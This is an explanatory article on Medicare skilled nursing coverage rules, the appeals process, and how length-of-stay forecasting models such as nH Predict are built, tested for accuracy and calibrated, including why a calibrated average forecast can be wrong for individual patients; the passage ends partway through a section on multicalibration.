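# From average recovery forecasts to individual coverage limits: how population predictions become personal entitlements, and how the step fails

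## Medicare rehabilitation coverage and the question a limit must answer

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Among other things, it pays for short stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Most eligible people now get their Medicare benefits through private insurers, some of which use statistical models to forecast how long a patient will stay in a facility. A forecast describes what usually happens to people with certain recorded characteristics, whereas a coverage limit is a date on which one person's covered care stops unless someone acts to extend it. Patients have sued UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest of these insurers, alleging that it let a forecast replace a physician's decision about their care. The company denies this.

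In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery and four days in hospital, she moves to a skilled nursing facility, and a model forecasts that people like her usually leave after 17 days. On day 17, she can walk a short way with a frame and an aide beside her. She also has diabetes, and the skin over one heel has begun to redden. Someone has to decide whether her coverage continues.

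Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is how long similar patients stayed, which the forecast estimates from past records. Those records count the days until a patient left, whether she got better, went back to hospital, died, or left because her insurer stopped paying. The second is whether this woman meets Medicare's coverage conditions today, and somebody has to examine her, or at least read her chart and her therapists' notes, to find out. The third is whether more care would help her. That depends on how she would do with another week in the facility compared with how she would do without it, and nobody can observe both.

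The forecast length of stay can easily differ from the stay Medicare should cover. Most patients like her may have left by day 17 because they could get to the bathroom alone by then. If she still cannot, she may need daily skilled care even though the forecast was right about them. Now suppose a man on day 9 of a forecast 17-day stay is already walking well and could see a therapist at home twice a week. More therapy would help him, but Medicare has no reason to pay for a bed for the remaining eight days. An entitlement is what the law says a person must receive if stated conditions hold, so each patient's entitlement depends on the coverage conditions.

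### The coverage conditions

Both sides of the litigation rely on the same statute. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) quotes the statute's central test, under which the patient must need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation "on a daily basis", and the care must be such that "as a practical matter" only a skilled nursing facility can provide it to an inpatient.

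The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines each part of this standard. A service counts as skilled if it is so complex that only professional or technical staff, or someone they supervise, can perform it safely and effectively. Looking after a plaster cast does not ordinarily qualify, but it may if the patient also has an acute skin condition. "Daily" means seven days a week, or at least five for therapy if the facility does not offer it every day, and a break of a day or two for exhaustion does not necessarily end coverage. The practical-matter test depends on the patient's condition and on whether a cheaper alternative is available and feasible. A patient passes it if travelling to and from the nearest place with the right services would be an excessive physical hardship. Patients must also meet entry conditions, chiefly a hospital stay of at least three days, though Medicare Advantage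 plans may waive this requirement.

One example in the regulations closely resembles the case of the woman with the broken hip. An aged patient with diabetes and angina is recovering from surgery on a fractured hip. She needs skin care, medicines, a diabetic diet, exercises and someone watching for complications. A properly instructed lay person could provide any one of these services but could not judge how they affect one another. Because the patient's age and immobility also make serious complications likely, managing the whole plan takes a nurse's skills. A reviewer who assessed each service separately could find none that required those skills and wrongly conclude that she did not need skilled care.

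Under the *Medicare Benefit Policy Manual* of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, a patient is "entitled" to payment for up to 100 days of covered care in each benefit period, subject to coinsurance. A benefit period ends once the patient has gone 60 days in a row without inpatient hospital or skilled nursing care. Within the 100-day maximum, the Code of Federal Regulations limits a patient's coverage to "only for days when he or she needs and receives" care at the required level, so a patient may well be entitled to 12 days, or to 60.

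None of the numbers in these rules is an average, and none of the conditions refers to how long other patients stayed. The closest the rules come to a group judgement is a presumption that applies in the first days of a stay. If the facility has correctly placed a patient in certain payment categories, the patient counts as meeting the level-of-care test until an early assessment, due by the eighth day. This presumption can only help the patient, and it lapses well before day 17. Once it lapses, the test depends on her own need on the day.

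### Coverage without improvement

For years, many people who applied these rules believed they also required the patient to be getting better. The January 2013 settlement of a class action, *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, rejected this "improvement standard". CMS's *Jimmo Settlement* page describes the agreement as a clarification of longstanding policy: coverage depends on the patient's need for skilled care, not on her potential for improvement. Skilled care that maintains her condition or slows her decline qualifies if she meets the other coverage requirements. The regulations had already provided for this, giving the example of a terminal cancer patient who may need skilled services.

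The old belief persisted, and four years after the settlement a federal judge found that CMS had not adequately explained the settlement's terms. According to *Judge Lays Out What CMS Must Do to Correct Jimmo Education Failings* (2017), from APTA, the physical therapists' professional association, the judge ordered CMS to publish a statement disavowing the improvement standard and to train the people who decide claims. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding Jimmo Settlement Agreement* now states that Medicare Advantage plans must also apply the settlement's coverage standard, and that coverage decisions require an individualised assessment of the patient.

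The settlement did not change the 100-day ceiling or the general requirement that care be "reasonable and necessary", so Medicare still does not cover treatment that could do nothing for a patient. CMS (2014) also noted that a reviewer may reasonably consider potential for improvement when the goal of treatment is to restore function. Coverage does end for a patient who has stopped improving, is not expected to improve again, and does not need skilled care to maintain her condition. A reviewer has to check all three conditions, so if a model forecasts that the woman with the broken hip will make no further gains after day 17, the reviewer must still find out whether she needs skilled care to keep the function she has.

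Time limits based on other patients predate the models. In Connecticut in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the contractors who processed Medicare claims generally allowed no more than two weeks of physical therapy in a nursing facility, and ended coverage once patients could walk 50 feet with supervision. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), federal judge José Cabranes held that such "rules of thumb" were unlawful because the regulations call for an individual assessment of each patient's need. He also found, based on the medical testimony, that patients respond to therapy at such different speeds that it is "difficult to predict" one patient's needs from the experience of others.

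That finding about prediction rests on what clinicians told a court some forty years ago, and a modern model might predict better than they thought possible. But the legal holding does not depend on the finding, so a two-week rule would have been just as unlawful if two weeks had been an excellent estimate of the average. Cabranes did not assume that all or even most of the patients refused under the rules should have been covered, and he declined to order a presumption in favour of whatever the treating physician prescribed.

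### Why a plan gains from a shorter stay

Under traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities directly. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each person enrolled, and the insurer pays for the care. The plan must cover the basic benefits that traditional Medicare provides and may add others, such as dental care. By 2023 more than 30 million people had enrolled in such plans, 58 per cent of them with three companies, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

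The plan's income for a member does not rise when she spends longer in a facility, so it keeps whatever it does not spend on her. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put traditional Medicare's average cost for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 at about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private plans negotiate their own rates, about which little is public, and patients who go to a facility are often sicker than those who go home, so the gap is only a rough guide to what a plan saves by sending one patient home instead. Ending a stay early saves the plan a day's rate for each day cut if it pays the facility by the day, but nothing if it pays a flat sum per stay.

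Facilities have the opposite incentive when they are paid by the day, as they are by traditional Medicare and some private plans. A facility with empty beds then has a financial reason to keep a patient who could manage at home, which is a good argument for reviewing stays. UnitedHealth Group argues that Congress created the private plans partly to control costs in ways the government could not, and it quotes CMS's view that such review helps to reduce inappropriate care. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Skilled nursing facilities must follow CMS guidelines for issuing NOMNC forms* describes a more administrative problem, in which members stay past the end of coverage because the facility mishandled the notice, adding days that may not be medically necessary.

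There is some evidence that patients can do well with less care after hospital. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a critic of the insurers, acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less of this care than people in traditional Medicare and had equal or better outcomes, such as fewer readmissions. Such comparisons mostly use data from 2018 or earlier. They suggest that some stays in traditional Medicare are longer than necessary, which is a reason to review stays, but they cannot show which patients could have left sooner.

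### Review, notice and appeal

Plans review care before it begins and again during the stay. The first review, called prior authorisation, determined in this woman's case whether the plan would pay for her to enter the facility. The second, called continued-stay review, determines whether the plan keeps paying. Traditional Medicare mostly checks claims after the patient has had the care.

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth reviews these stays. The company says naviHealth's care coordinators, typically nurses or physical therapists, can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a physician, who decides. The company also says that coordinators use naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, to plan discharges and help set review dates, and that physicians do not rely on it to deny care.

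When a plan decides to stop paying, it issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient must receive the notice at least two calendar days before coverage ends, and many plans require the facility's staff to deliver it, according to the nursing association AAPACN. If day 17 is to be the woman's last covered day, the plan must therefore decide by day 15, which requires some prediction of her condition on day 17. Predicting two days ahead for a patient whom staff see every day is much easier than forecasting her whole stay from her records at admission.

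She then has until noon on day 16 to request a fast appeal, under the timetable in the Medicare Rights Center's *MA Ending Care Appeals Packet* (2026). A Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer under contract with CMS, should decide the appeal by the day her coverage is due to end. A 2003 rule that grew out of the settlement of an earlier lawsuit established this process (Federal Register, 2003).

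Under the regulation, reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, the plan bears the burden of proving that ending coverage is correct. It must also send the patient a detailed explanation that includes facts specific to her. A letter saying only that people like her usually leave after 17 days would not meet this requirement. Acentra Health, one of the organisations that hear these appeals, says in its *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026) that the central question is whether the patient requires daily skilled services that only a skilled nursing facility can safely and effectively provide. It advises plans to base decisions on "clinical status, not timelines". It attributes repeated notices to the same patient partly to plans that rely on timelines, and partly to facilities whose records do not show why the patient still needs daily care.

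Since January 2025 the rules have been somewhat more favorable to patients. A patient who misses the deadline can still take a fast appeal to the independent reviewer; before, she had to go back to the plan. Leaving the facility no longer ends her right to appeal. If she wins and the plan later issues a second notice, the plan must explain what has changed in her condition.

If she loses, she has 60 days to ask the same organisation to have different staff review the case again, and it should answer within 14 days. She can then seek a hearing before an administrative law judge, if enough money is at stake, and after that appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal district court. None of these last three has a deadline for its decision. If she stays in the facility after day 17, she owes the cost of every further day unless an appeal succeeds.

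## How a length-of-stay forecast is made

The forecast of 17 days for the woman with the broken hip comes from records of other people's stays. An analyst collects those records, decides which facts about each patient to use, and fits a model that relates those facts to the number of days each patient stayed. Staff then enter the same facts about her, and the model returns the forecast. Someone who sees only "17 days" on a report cannot tell which records or method produced it.

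### Records and characteristics

*Length of Stay Calculation*, a guide from AHCA/NCAL, the trade association for US nursing facilities, describes a calculation based on the Minimum Data Set, the standard assessments that facilities complete for their residents. The calculation includes only new admissions from a hospital. It gives the median stay and the share of patients who stay no more than 7, 14, 20 or 45 days.

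The choice of characteristics depends heavily on what the records contain. *Variation in skilled nursing facility practice patterns* (Fitch, Broulette and colleagues, 2024) analysed 627,095 stays under traditional Medicare. The study was done for Milliman, a consultancy that advises insurers. Its inputs included age, sex, race, hospital diagnosis, other illnesses, dementia, and days in hospital and intensive care. The researchers fitted a linear regression, which adds or subtracts days for each characteristic, and removed weak inputs one at a time until further removals no longer improved the balance between accuracy and simplicity. They had no direct measure of whether a patient could walk or wash on arrival, which matters a great deal to a therapist deciding whether the patient can go home.

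A fitted model gives the same forecast for any two patients with the same recorded inputs. If one of them lives alone up three flights of stairs and nobody has recorded it, the forecast cannot reflect it.

### Mean, median and most common stay

Most stays last a few weeks or less, and a small number last for months or years. In the nursing home data used in *An Analytics-based Decision Support System for Resource Planning under Heterogeneous Service Demand* (2021), more than 90 per cent of residents stayed 100 days or less, while most of the others stayed well over a year. Statisticians call this kind of distribution right-skewed because its graph has a long tail on the right. The few very long stays raise the mean but have little effect on the median.

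Suppose stays among women like the one with the broken hip follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of days follows a bell curve. Let the median be m = 17 days and the standard deviation of the logarithms be σ = 0.7. The most common stay is then m·exp(−σ²), about 10 days, and the mean is m·exp(σ²/2), about 22 days. So 10, 17 and 22 days are all reasonable answers to how long such patients usually stay. Half of the patients are still in the facility after day 17, and more than a third after day 22.

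Whether a model forecasts the mean or the median length of stay depends partly on how its developers trained it. If they minimise the squared errors, the model estimates the mean, and if they minimise the absolute errors, it estimates the median. The two could easily differ by five days, so an "estimated length of stay" is ambiguous unless the report says which one it is.

### The main kinds of model

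Many analysts deal with the skew by fitting a regression to the logarithm of the days. Each characteristic then multiplies the stay instead of adding to it, so a coefficient of 0.2 lengthens the forecast by about 22 per cent, whether it starts at 10 days or 40. Converting the forecast back into days gives roughly the median, so an analyst who wants the mean must correct it. Taking logarithms does not always remove the skew. *Synergistic patient factors are driving recent increased pediatric urgent care demand* measured visits to children's urgent care in minutes and found that the distribution was still right-skewed after taking logarithms, and that the linear model overestimated the longer visits.

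Ordinary regression needs a finished stay for every patient, but some patients are still in the facility when the analyst extracts the records. Leaving them out makes the forecast too short, because the recent patients whose stays have ended are the ones who left quickly. Survival models keep them in. For each day, the analyst divides the number of patients who left by the number who were present at the start. If 60 patients reach day 10 and 6 leave that day, the chance of staying past day 10, for someone who got that far, is 90 per cent. Multiplying these daily chances gives the share of patients who stay longer than t days:

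S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here d is the number who left on a given day and n the number present. The median stay is the day S(t) falls to one half. A patient admitted 12 days before the extraction counts in n for 12 days and then drops out of the calculation. More complex versions let the daily chance of leaving vary with age, diagnosis or function.

Survival models can also separate the reasons for leaving. In the cohort behind ePrognosis' *Burke Skilled Nursing Facility Prognosis Score*, 19 per cent of patients went back to hospital during their stay, and 11 per cent died during it or within 30 days of discharge. A model that treats all departures alike may forecast a short stay for a very frail woman because she is likely to be back in hospital within a week. A competing-risks model estimates a separate daily chance for each way of leaving. *Modelling in-hospital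 length of stay* (Espinosa-Moreno, García-García and colleagues, 2025) did this for hospital patients, with favourable discharge and deterioration as the two outcomes. The 2021 nursing home study also modelled competing discharge destinations.

Tree ensembles combine many regression trees. A regression tree splits past patients by yes-or-no conditions, such as being over 80 or unable to stand unaided, and forecasts the average stay in the new patient's group. A random forest averages trees that are each grown on a random sample of the records. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain. Both methods can pick up combinations of characteristics that an analyst would have to specify by hand in a regression, for instance if diabetes lengthens stays mainly after surgery. But because they average past outcomes, they tend to forecast stays too close to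 the average for unusual patients, and the random forest in the urgent care study underestimated the longer visits.

Developers sometimes remove extreme stays before fitting a model. *Expected length of stay in residential aged care facilities in Australia*, which compared tree ensembles with linear regression on 509,142 records of long-term care, excluded stays of under three months or over 94 months. Removing the longest stays prevents a few of them from dominating the fit, but the model is then fitted without data on the people who stayed longest.

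A developer can also forecast without an equation, by finding past patients who resemble the new one and reporting their average or median stay. The result depends on how the developer defines similarity and which past patients are in the pool. The number describes ordinary practice if the pool includes patients from all facilities, but it is closer to a target if the pool includes only patients from the facilities with the shortest stays.

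### What is known about nH Predict

In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients. They take this description from reporting by the news outlet STAT. MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018) gives a smaller figure of four million records, which naviHealth had been collecting since the mid-1990s. AVIA Marketplace's *naviHealth Predict*, an undated product listing, gives nearly three million. The database has probably grown over time. UnitedHealth Group says the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

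The fullest public account of the method seems to be a naviHealth white paper, *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, 2019). It describes a tool that measures function in three areas: basic mobility, daily activities such as dressing, and applied cognition, which includes memory and communication. The software selects from a bank of 269 questions as it goes, so staff need to answer only 20 to 25. Each patient also has a score for the severity of her other illnesses and belongs to one of 17 impairment groups, based on the main reason for her admission.

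For the woman with the broken hip, the tool would probably use her fracture, her diabetes, and how well she could move and think when she arrived. The redness on her heel appeared later, so it could not have affected a forecast made at admission. But Leibensberger writes that the care team reviews barriers to discharge during the stay and adjusts the expected length accordingly.

UnitedHealth lists six outputs: the functional gains a patient may make in the facility, the caregiver support she will need at discharge, her potential for hospital readmission, her estimated length of stay, the intensity of therapy, and where similar members went afterwards. The company says these help a coordinator arrange home care or order safety equipment in good time. A family who learns in the first week that the patient will probably need several hours of help a day has time to find it, and the forecast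 can be useful for this even if it is off by several days.

According to Leibensberger, naviHealth compared each patient's actual results with matched records from a "Best Practice" dataset, drawn from "top performing" facilities that were chosen partly for efficiency. Leibensberger refers to a "target" length of stay and calls the tool's figures for length of stay and therapy hours "utilization targets". The paper does not say outright that the number on an individual patient's report comes from the same dataset, and naviHealth may have changed the tool since 2019. If it does, the estimate is shorter than the average stay of similar patients across all facilities, and a patient who stays longer than estimated may be typical.

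The white paper also reports that average stays at one health plan in the Northeast fell between 2014 and 2019 from a high of 18.7 days to a low of 14.1, or from 29 per cent above the target to 3 per cent below it. Readmissions fell by 3 per cent, more patients went home, and function at discharge stayed about the same. These are the company's own figures for a plan that used its services, and there was no comparison group, so other changes could account for some of the improvement. Still, the figures are consistent with many of the earlier stays having been longer than necessary. Leibensberger adds that it would be a "gross misinterpretation" to conclude that 14.1 days is right for every patient.

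naviHealth has not publicly stated what kind of model nH Predict uses, whether its estimate is a mean or a median, or how many days the estimate is typically off by. The company does not appear to have published a peer-reviewed validation of the tool or a patent describing it.

The litigation may not fill these gaps. UnitedHealth objected to handing over the tool's data, rules and source code, arguing that the patients' contract claims depend on who made the coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) largely accepted this argument and exempted those materials, along with the medical guidelines behind the tool. UnitedHealth must still produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. In September, the same court's *Scheduling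 Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October 2026 to disclose their experts.

By contrast, anyone can check the model in *Prediction of Discharge Functional Independence Measure Scores From Routine Admission Variables*, which forecasts how well stroke patients will function when they leave rehabilitation. It gives the whole equation for the motor score, which runs from 13 to 91:

39.241 − 0.238 × age − 0.096 × days from stroke to admission + 0.826 × motor score at admission + 0.581 × cognitive score at admission

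An 80-year-old who arrives 20 days after a stroke with a motor score of 40 and a cognitive score of 25 gets a forecast motor score of about 66. The study reports an average error of 11.8 points, with the model explaining 68 per cent of the variance in the motor score. A family could therefore calculate the forecast themselves and see how far to trust it.

### How accurate such forecasts are

Recent accuracy studies mostly concern hospitals, and many test only forecasts of whether a stay will be long. Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, screened 4,115 records and found nine eligible studies. The models with a low risk of bias had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen long-stay patient than to a randomly chosen short-stay one, so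 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* pooled ten studies of intensive care and found a higher AUROC, 0.90, for prolonged stays.

Sorting patients in this way can be enough for planning. In *Predicting Geriatric Rehabilitation Stays of ≤4 Weeks After Hip Fracture Surgery*, Krakers, Wouda and colleagues (2026) want to identify Dutch patients who are likely to leave rehabilitation within four weeks, so that staff can organise support at home early. But nobody can tell from an AUROC, even a high one, whether to expect a stay of 15 days or 25. In *Length of postoperative stay prediction in elderly patients with hip fractures*, Hu, Qu and colleagues (2026) object that reducing stays to long or short loses information, so they try to predict the number of days instead.

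Studies that predict days vary widely in their results. In *Explainable Boosting Machine Predicting Length of Stay After Liver Surgery*, the median stay was 4 days, and the middle half of patients stayed between 3 and 6. All four machine-learning models were wrong by about 3 days on average. A linear regression with three inputs was wrong by an average of 3.3 days and had an R² of −0.02. R² is the share of the variation in patients' stays that a model explains, so −0.02 means that forecasting the average stay for every patient would have been slightly more accurate.

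*Machine Learning Application in Healthcare* reports far better results from 2.1 million hospital stays in New York. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, was wrong by 1.4 days on average and explained 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 2.9 days and 53 per cent for linear regression. Results this good make the inputs worth checking, because hospital billing records usually include facts that nobody knows on the day of admission, such as the total charges. A model that uses them will look much more accurate than it could be for a new patient. The urgent care study shows how this can happen. Its linear model explained 84 per cent of the variance and its random forest 83 per cent, but the forest's two most important inputs were the times at which the child left and arrived, and the difference between them is usually the length of the visit.

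The choice of method therefore seems to matter less than what the developers knew about each patient and when they knew it. Forecasts of function at discharge also improve if someone reassesses the patient partway through the stay. *Time-updated Prediction of Discharge Functional Independence in Patients with Stroke* compared forecasts made at admission with forecasts made three weeks later, for patients who arrived with severe disability. The later forecasts explained about 12 percentage points more of the variance, although according to the study, a gain in R² is not necessarily clinically important.

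There is little good evidence on how many days forecasts of skilled nursing stays are off by. The errors are probably larger than in the liver study, because the stays last weeks and depend more on circumstances outside the facility. The 2021 nursing home study compared its model's predicted survival curves with the observed ones and found a good match. The model was therefore well calibrated, meaning that it predicted about the right number of departures in each period, but it could still have been wrong about which patients left when.

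### Recorded stays and needed days

Even a model that predicted every recorded stay perfectly would not predict how long patients meet Medicare's coverage conditions. AHCA/NCAL cautions that length of stay measures resource use, not quality of care. The number of days a patient needed is different from both, and the records seldom include it.

Length-of-stay data reflect payment rules as well as recovery. Fitch and colleagues found that unusually many stays ended on day 20, just before patients in traditional Medicare start to pay a daily share of the cost, and on day 100, when coverage runs out. They also found smaller peaks at 7, 14 and 28 days, which they attribute to facilities that review patients once a week. Recovery does not follow a weekly schedule, so some of these patients could presumably have left a little earlier. Some of those who left on day 20 might have stayed if the next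 day had been free.

Length of stay also varies by location. After adjusting for differences between patients, Fitch and colleagues found average stays of about 21 days around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and about 35 days on Long Island. Among 25 large facilities in the Chicago area, the averages ranged from under 18 days to over 31. They conclude that local habits explain much of the variation and that many stays could be shorter. This is plausible, but without a direct measure of function on arrival, they cannot rule out that some facilities admit weaker patients. The averages also don't show whether patients leave too early in some places or stay too long in others.

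The records also reflect insurers' decisions. Skilled Nursing News' *Despite Shorter Stays, Medicare Advantage Improved Skilled Nursing Outcomes* (2018) describes a study of more than 287,000 patients with hip fractures, in which members of private plans spent 5.1 fewer days in the facility than patients in traditional Medicare. Home Health Line's *Study compares post-acute care results among MA, traditional Medicare patients* summarises a more recent study, which found a difference of 6.3 days among people hospitalised between 2015 and 2021. The patients in the two programmes may differ in ways the studies missed, but a gap of this size suggests that a model trained on one group would give poor forecasts for the other.

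The length of a nursing facility stay also depends on what happens before it starts. AJMC (2025) reported on research that linked private plans to longer hospital stays. The researchers suggested that policymakers may need to tackle administrative barriers to discharge. A patient who waits four extra days in hospital for a decision starts her nursing facility stay later in her recovery. The mix of patients also changes over time. A source quoted in Skilled Nursing News' *Slower Hospital Discharge of Medicare Advantage Patients Shapes SNF Admissions Practices* (2025) described a shift in western Pennsylvania towards sending people home with visiting care, which left nursing facilities with sicker patients. Records from the 1990s may therefore be a poor guide to the people who arrive now.

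The patient's home situation also affects how long she stays. UnitedHealth's examples of barriers to a safe discharge include missing home care, missing safety equipment and the need for a different place to live. Any of these can keep a patient in a facility after she has stopped needing daily skilled care. A devoted family can also take her home while she still qualifies to stay.

Three hypothetical patients have database entries that differ only in length of stay. One leaves on day 14, when she no longer needs daily skilled care. Another leaves on day 17 because her insurer has stopped paying, although she would have met the coverage conditions until day 25. The third meets them until day 12 but stays until day 20, while her son has a ramp built. The recorded stays and the needed days both average 17, but the two figures match only for the first patient. The averages agree because the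 errors for the other two cancel, and they would differ if insurers had ended coverage early more often than families had delayed discharge.

Statistical methods can only partly correct for this. If an analyst counts the second patient as an ordinary discharge, the insurer's decision affects the forecasts for later patients, and refitting the model to stays that it helped to shorten can make the problem worse. Survival models let the analyst treat her stay as unfinished on day 17 instead. This assumes that she would have stayed about as long as similar patients who were still in the facility, which is doubtful if the insurer picked the patients who seemed closest to going home. Training a model on the days patients needed would require someone to judge whether each past patient still met the coverage conditions on each day, including the days after coverage ended.

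## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

A model is calibrated if, for each length of stay it forecasts, the patients given that forecast stay that long on average. Calibration helps an insurer set a budget or a facility plan its beds, because errors in opposite directions cancel over many patients. For the woman with the broken hip, it means only that patients who got the same 17-day forecast stayed 17 days on average.

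### Calibration for a number of days

Let X stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, f(X) for the model's forecast and Y for the days she stays. The model is calibrated if, for every value f that it forecasts,

E[Y | f(X) = f] = f

The left-hand side is the average stay among patients whose forecast was f. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) distinguish this condition from a weaker one, E[Y] = E[f(X)], which only requires the average forecast to equal the average stay across all patients. Suppose a model forecasts 10 days for patients who average 15, and 30 days for an equal number who average 25. The model meets the weaker condition because the forecasts and the stays both average 20 days, but each forecast differs from its group's average stay by five days.

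In both conditions Y is the recorded stay, not the number of days the patient needed.

A model can also forecast a quantile, such as the length of stay that 90 per cent of patients do not exceed. If the stated 90th percentile is 30 days, then one in ten of the patients with that forecast should stay longer than 30 days. This requirement also has a weaker version, in which one in ten patients overall exceed the percentile stated for them. Suppose the model states 25 days for half the patients, of whom 18 per cent stay longer, and 40 days for the other half, of whom 2 per cent do. The overall share is 10 per cent, but the 25-day figure is much too low. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) points out that the usual definition for regression models is the overall one, so a developer can correctly describe percentiles like these as calibrated.

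The strictest condition of this kind requires that, among patients with the same forecast distribution, the actual lengths of stay follow that distribution. Resin and colleagues consider this very difficult, if not impossible, to check for outcomes such as the number of days stayed.

### Four levels and how analysts check them

Medical researchers mostly assess calibration on a scale designed for models that predict the risk of an event, such as a stay of more than 20 days. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four increasingly strict levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

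Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the share of patients who had the event. If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 300 long stays and 360 occur, the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.2, and the model underestimates the risk.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. The analyst fits the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

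The slope b should be 1. If it is lower, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. If it is higher, they are too close to the average. To find the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a, which should be 0 and is negative if the model overestimates risk. For forecasts in days, the analyst can regress actual stays on forecast stays. The model that forecast 10 and 30 days for patients who averaged 15 and 25 has a slope of 0.5, because its forecasts differ by 20 days but the average stays differ by only 10.

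Moderate calibration means that among patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, 10 in 100 have the event, and likewise for every other predicted risk. For forecasts in days, the equivalent condition is E[Y | f(X) = f] = f. Analysts check calibration by plotting observed outcomes against predictions and looking for departures from the diagonal. A model can have a perfect intercept and slope without being moderately calibrated. Suppose it forecasts 10, 20 and 30 days for three equal-sized groups whose actual averages are 12, 16 and 32 days. The overall average is right and the slope is 1, but all three forecasts are wrong.

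A precise calibration plot needs a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. They advise against the commonly used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and returns a single P value. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that such tests often mislead, because a poorly calibrated model can pass in a small sample and a trivial error can make a model fail in a very large one.

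Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of the characteristics in the model. The 2019 paper calls this "utopic", and counting the combinations shows why. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics make 1,048,576 combinations, so even a database of six million patients, the largest figure anyone has given for nH Predict, would hold fewer than six patients per combination on average. Nobody knows real patients' true risks, but researchers can test for something close to strong calibration in a simulation, where they set each patient's true risk themselves. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does this, and counts a model as approximately strongly calibrated only if, among other things, nine in ten of its errors are no larger than three percentage points.

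Many developers do not report calibration. *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions*, a systematic review, found calibration measures for only 20 per cent of models, though the models that had them seemed adequately calibrated. The omission can matter a great deal when decisions depend on a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues compare two cardiovascular risk models tested on two million people in the UK. The models ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But at the usual 20 per cent threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other overestimated risk and selected 206.

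### A calibrated forecast that is wrong for every patient

Suppose a model forecasts a 20-day stay for every patient. Half the patients stay 14 days and half stay 26. The average stay is 20 days, so the model is calibrated, but every forecast is wrong by six days. Any model that forecasts a group's average for all its members is calibrated for that group, however different the members are.

If the patients who stay 26 days are the ones who live alone, and the records show who lives alone, an analyst can find the error by comparing the two groups. A new model that forecasts 26 days for patients who live alone and 14 for the rest is much more useful. Both models are calibrated, so the analyst needs a measure of accuracy to tell which is better, such as the mean squared error, which is 36 for the old model and zero for the new one.

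If nobody recorded who lives alone, the analyst cannot make this comparison. In this simple example, she would still notice that no patient stays 20 days and suspect that there are two kinds of patient. Real stays vary too much to show such a gap. If the stays in each half followed a bell curve around 14 or 26 days with a standard deviation of seven days, the combined data would have a single peak at 20 days and look like one group of patients.

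Even strong calibration would not reveal the problem. It requires correct averages only for each combination of characteristics that the model uses. If the model doesn't use living situation, 20 days is the correct average for every combination. The forecast would then meet a standard that Van Calster and colleagues consider unattainable, yet still be wrong by six days for every patient.

Such hidden differences could be large in rehabilitation. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital in Pavia, Italy, where rehabilitation stays averaged 30 days and the middle half lasted between 16 and 35. Their best model for these patients used diagnoses, tests and other records from the first day and from earlier admissions at the hospital. It explained 36 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of length of stay. Some of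 the remaining variance is presumably due to chance or to complications that nobody could have foreseen on the first day, and some is probably due to stable facts about patients that the records leave out. A calibration plot cannot show how much comes from each source.

### Calibration across many subgroups

Where the records do contain the relevant trait, developers can require more than overall calibration. Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing a separate calibration plot for each important subgroup. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed a more systematic version, multicalibration, as a protection against discrimination. The developer specifies a collection of subgroups, which may overlap, and the model must be calibrated within each of them to within a tolerance α. The paper deals with yes-or-no events, but the condition is easy to write for days:

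|E[Y | f(X) = f, X in S] − f| ≤ α, for every subgroup S in the collection

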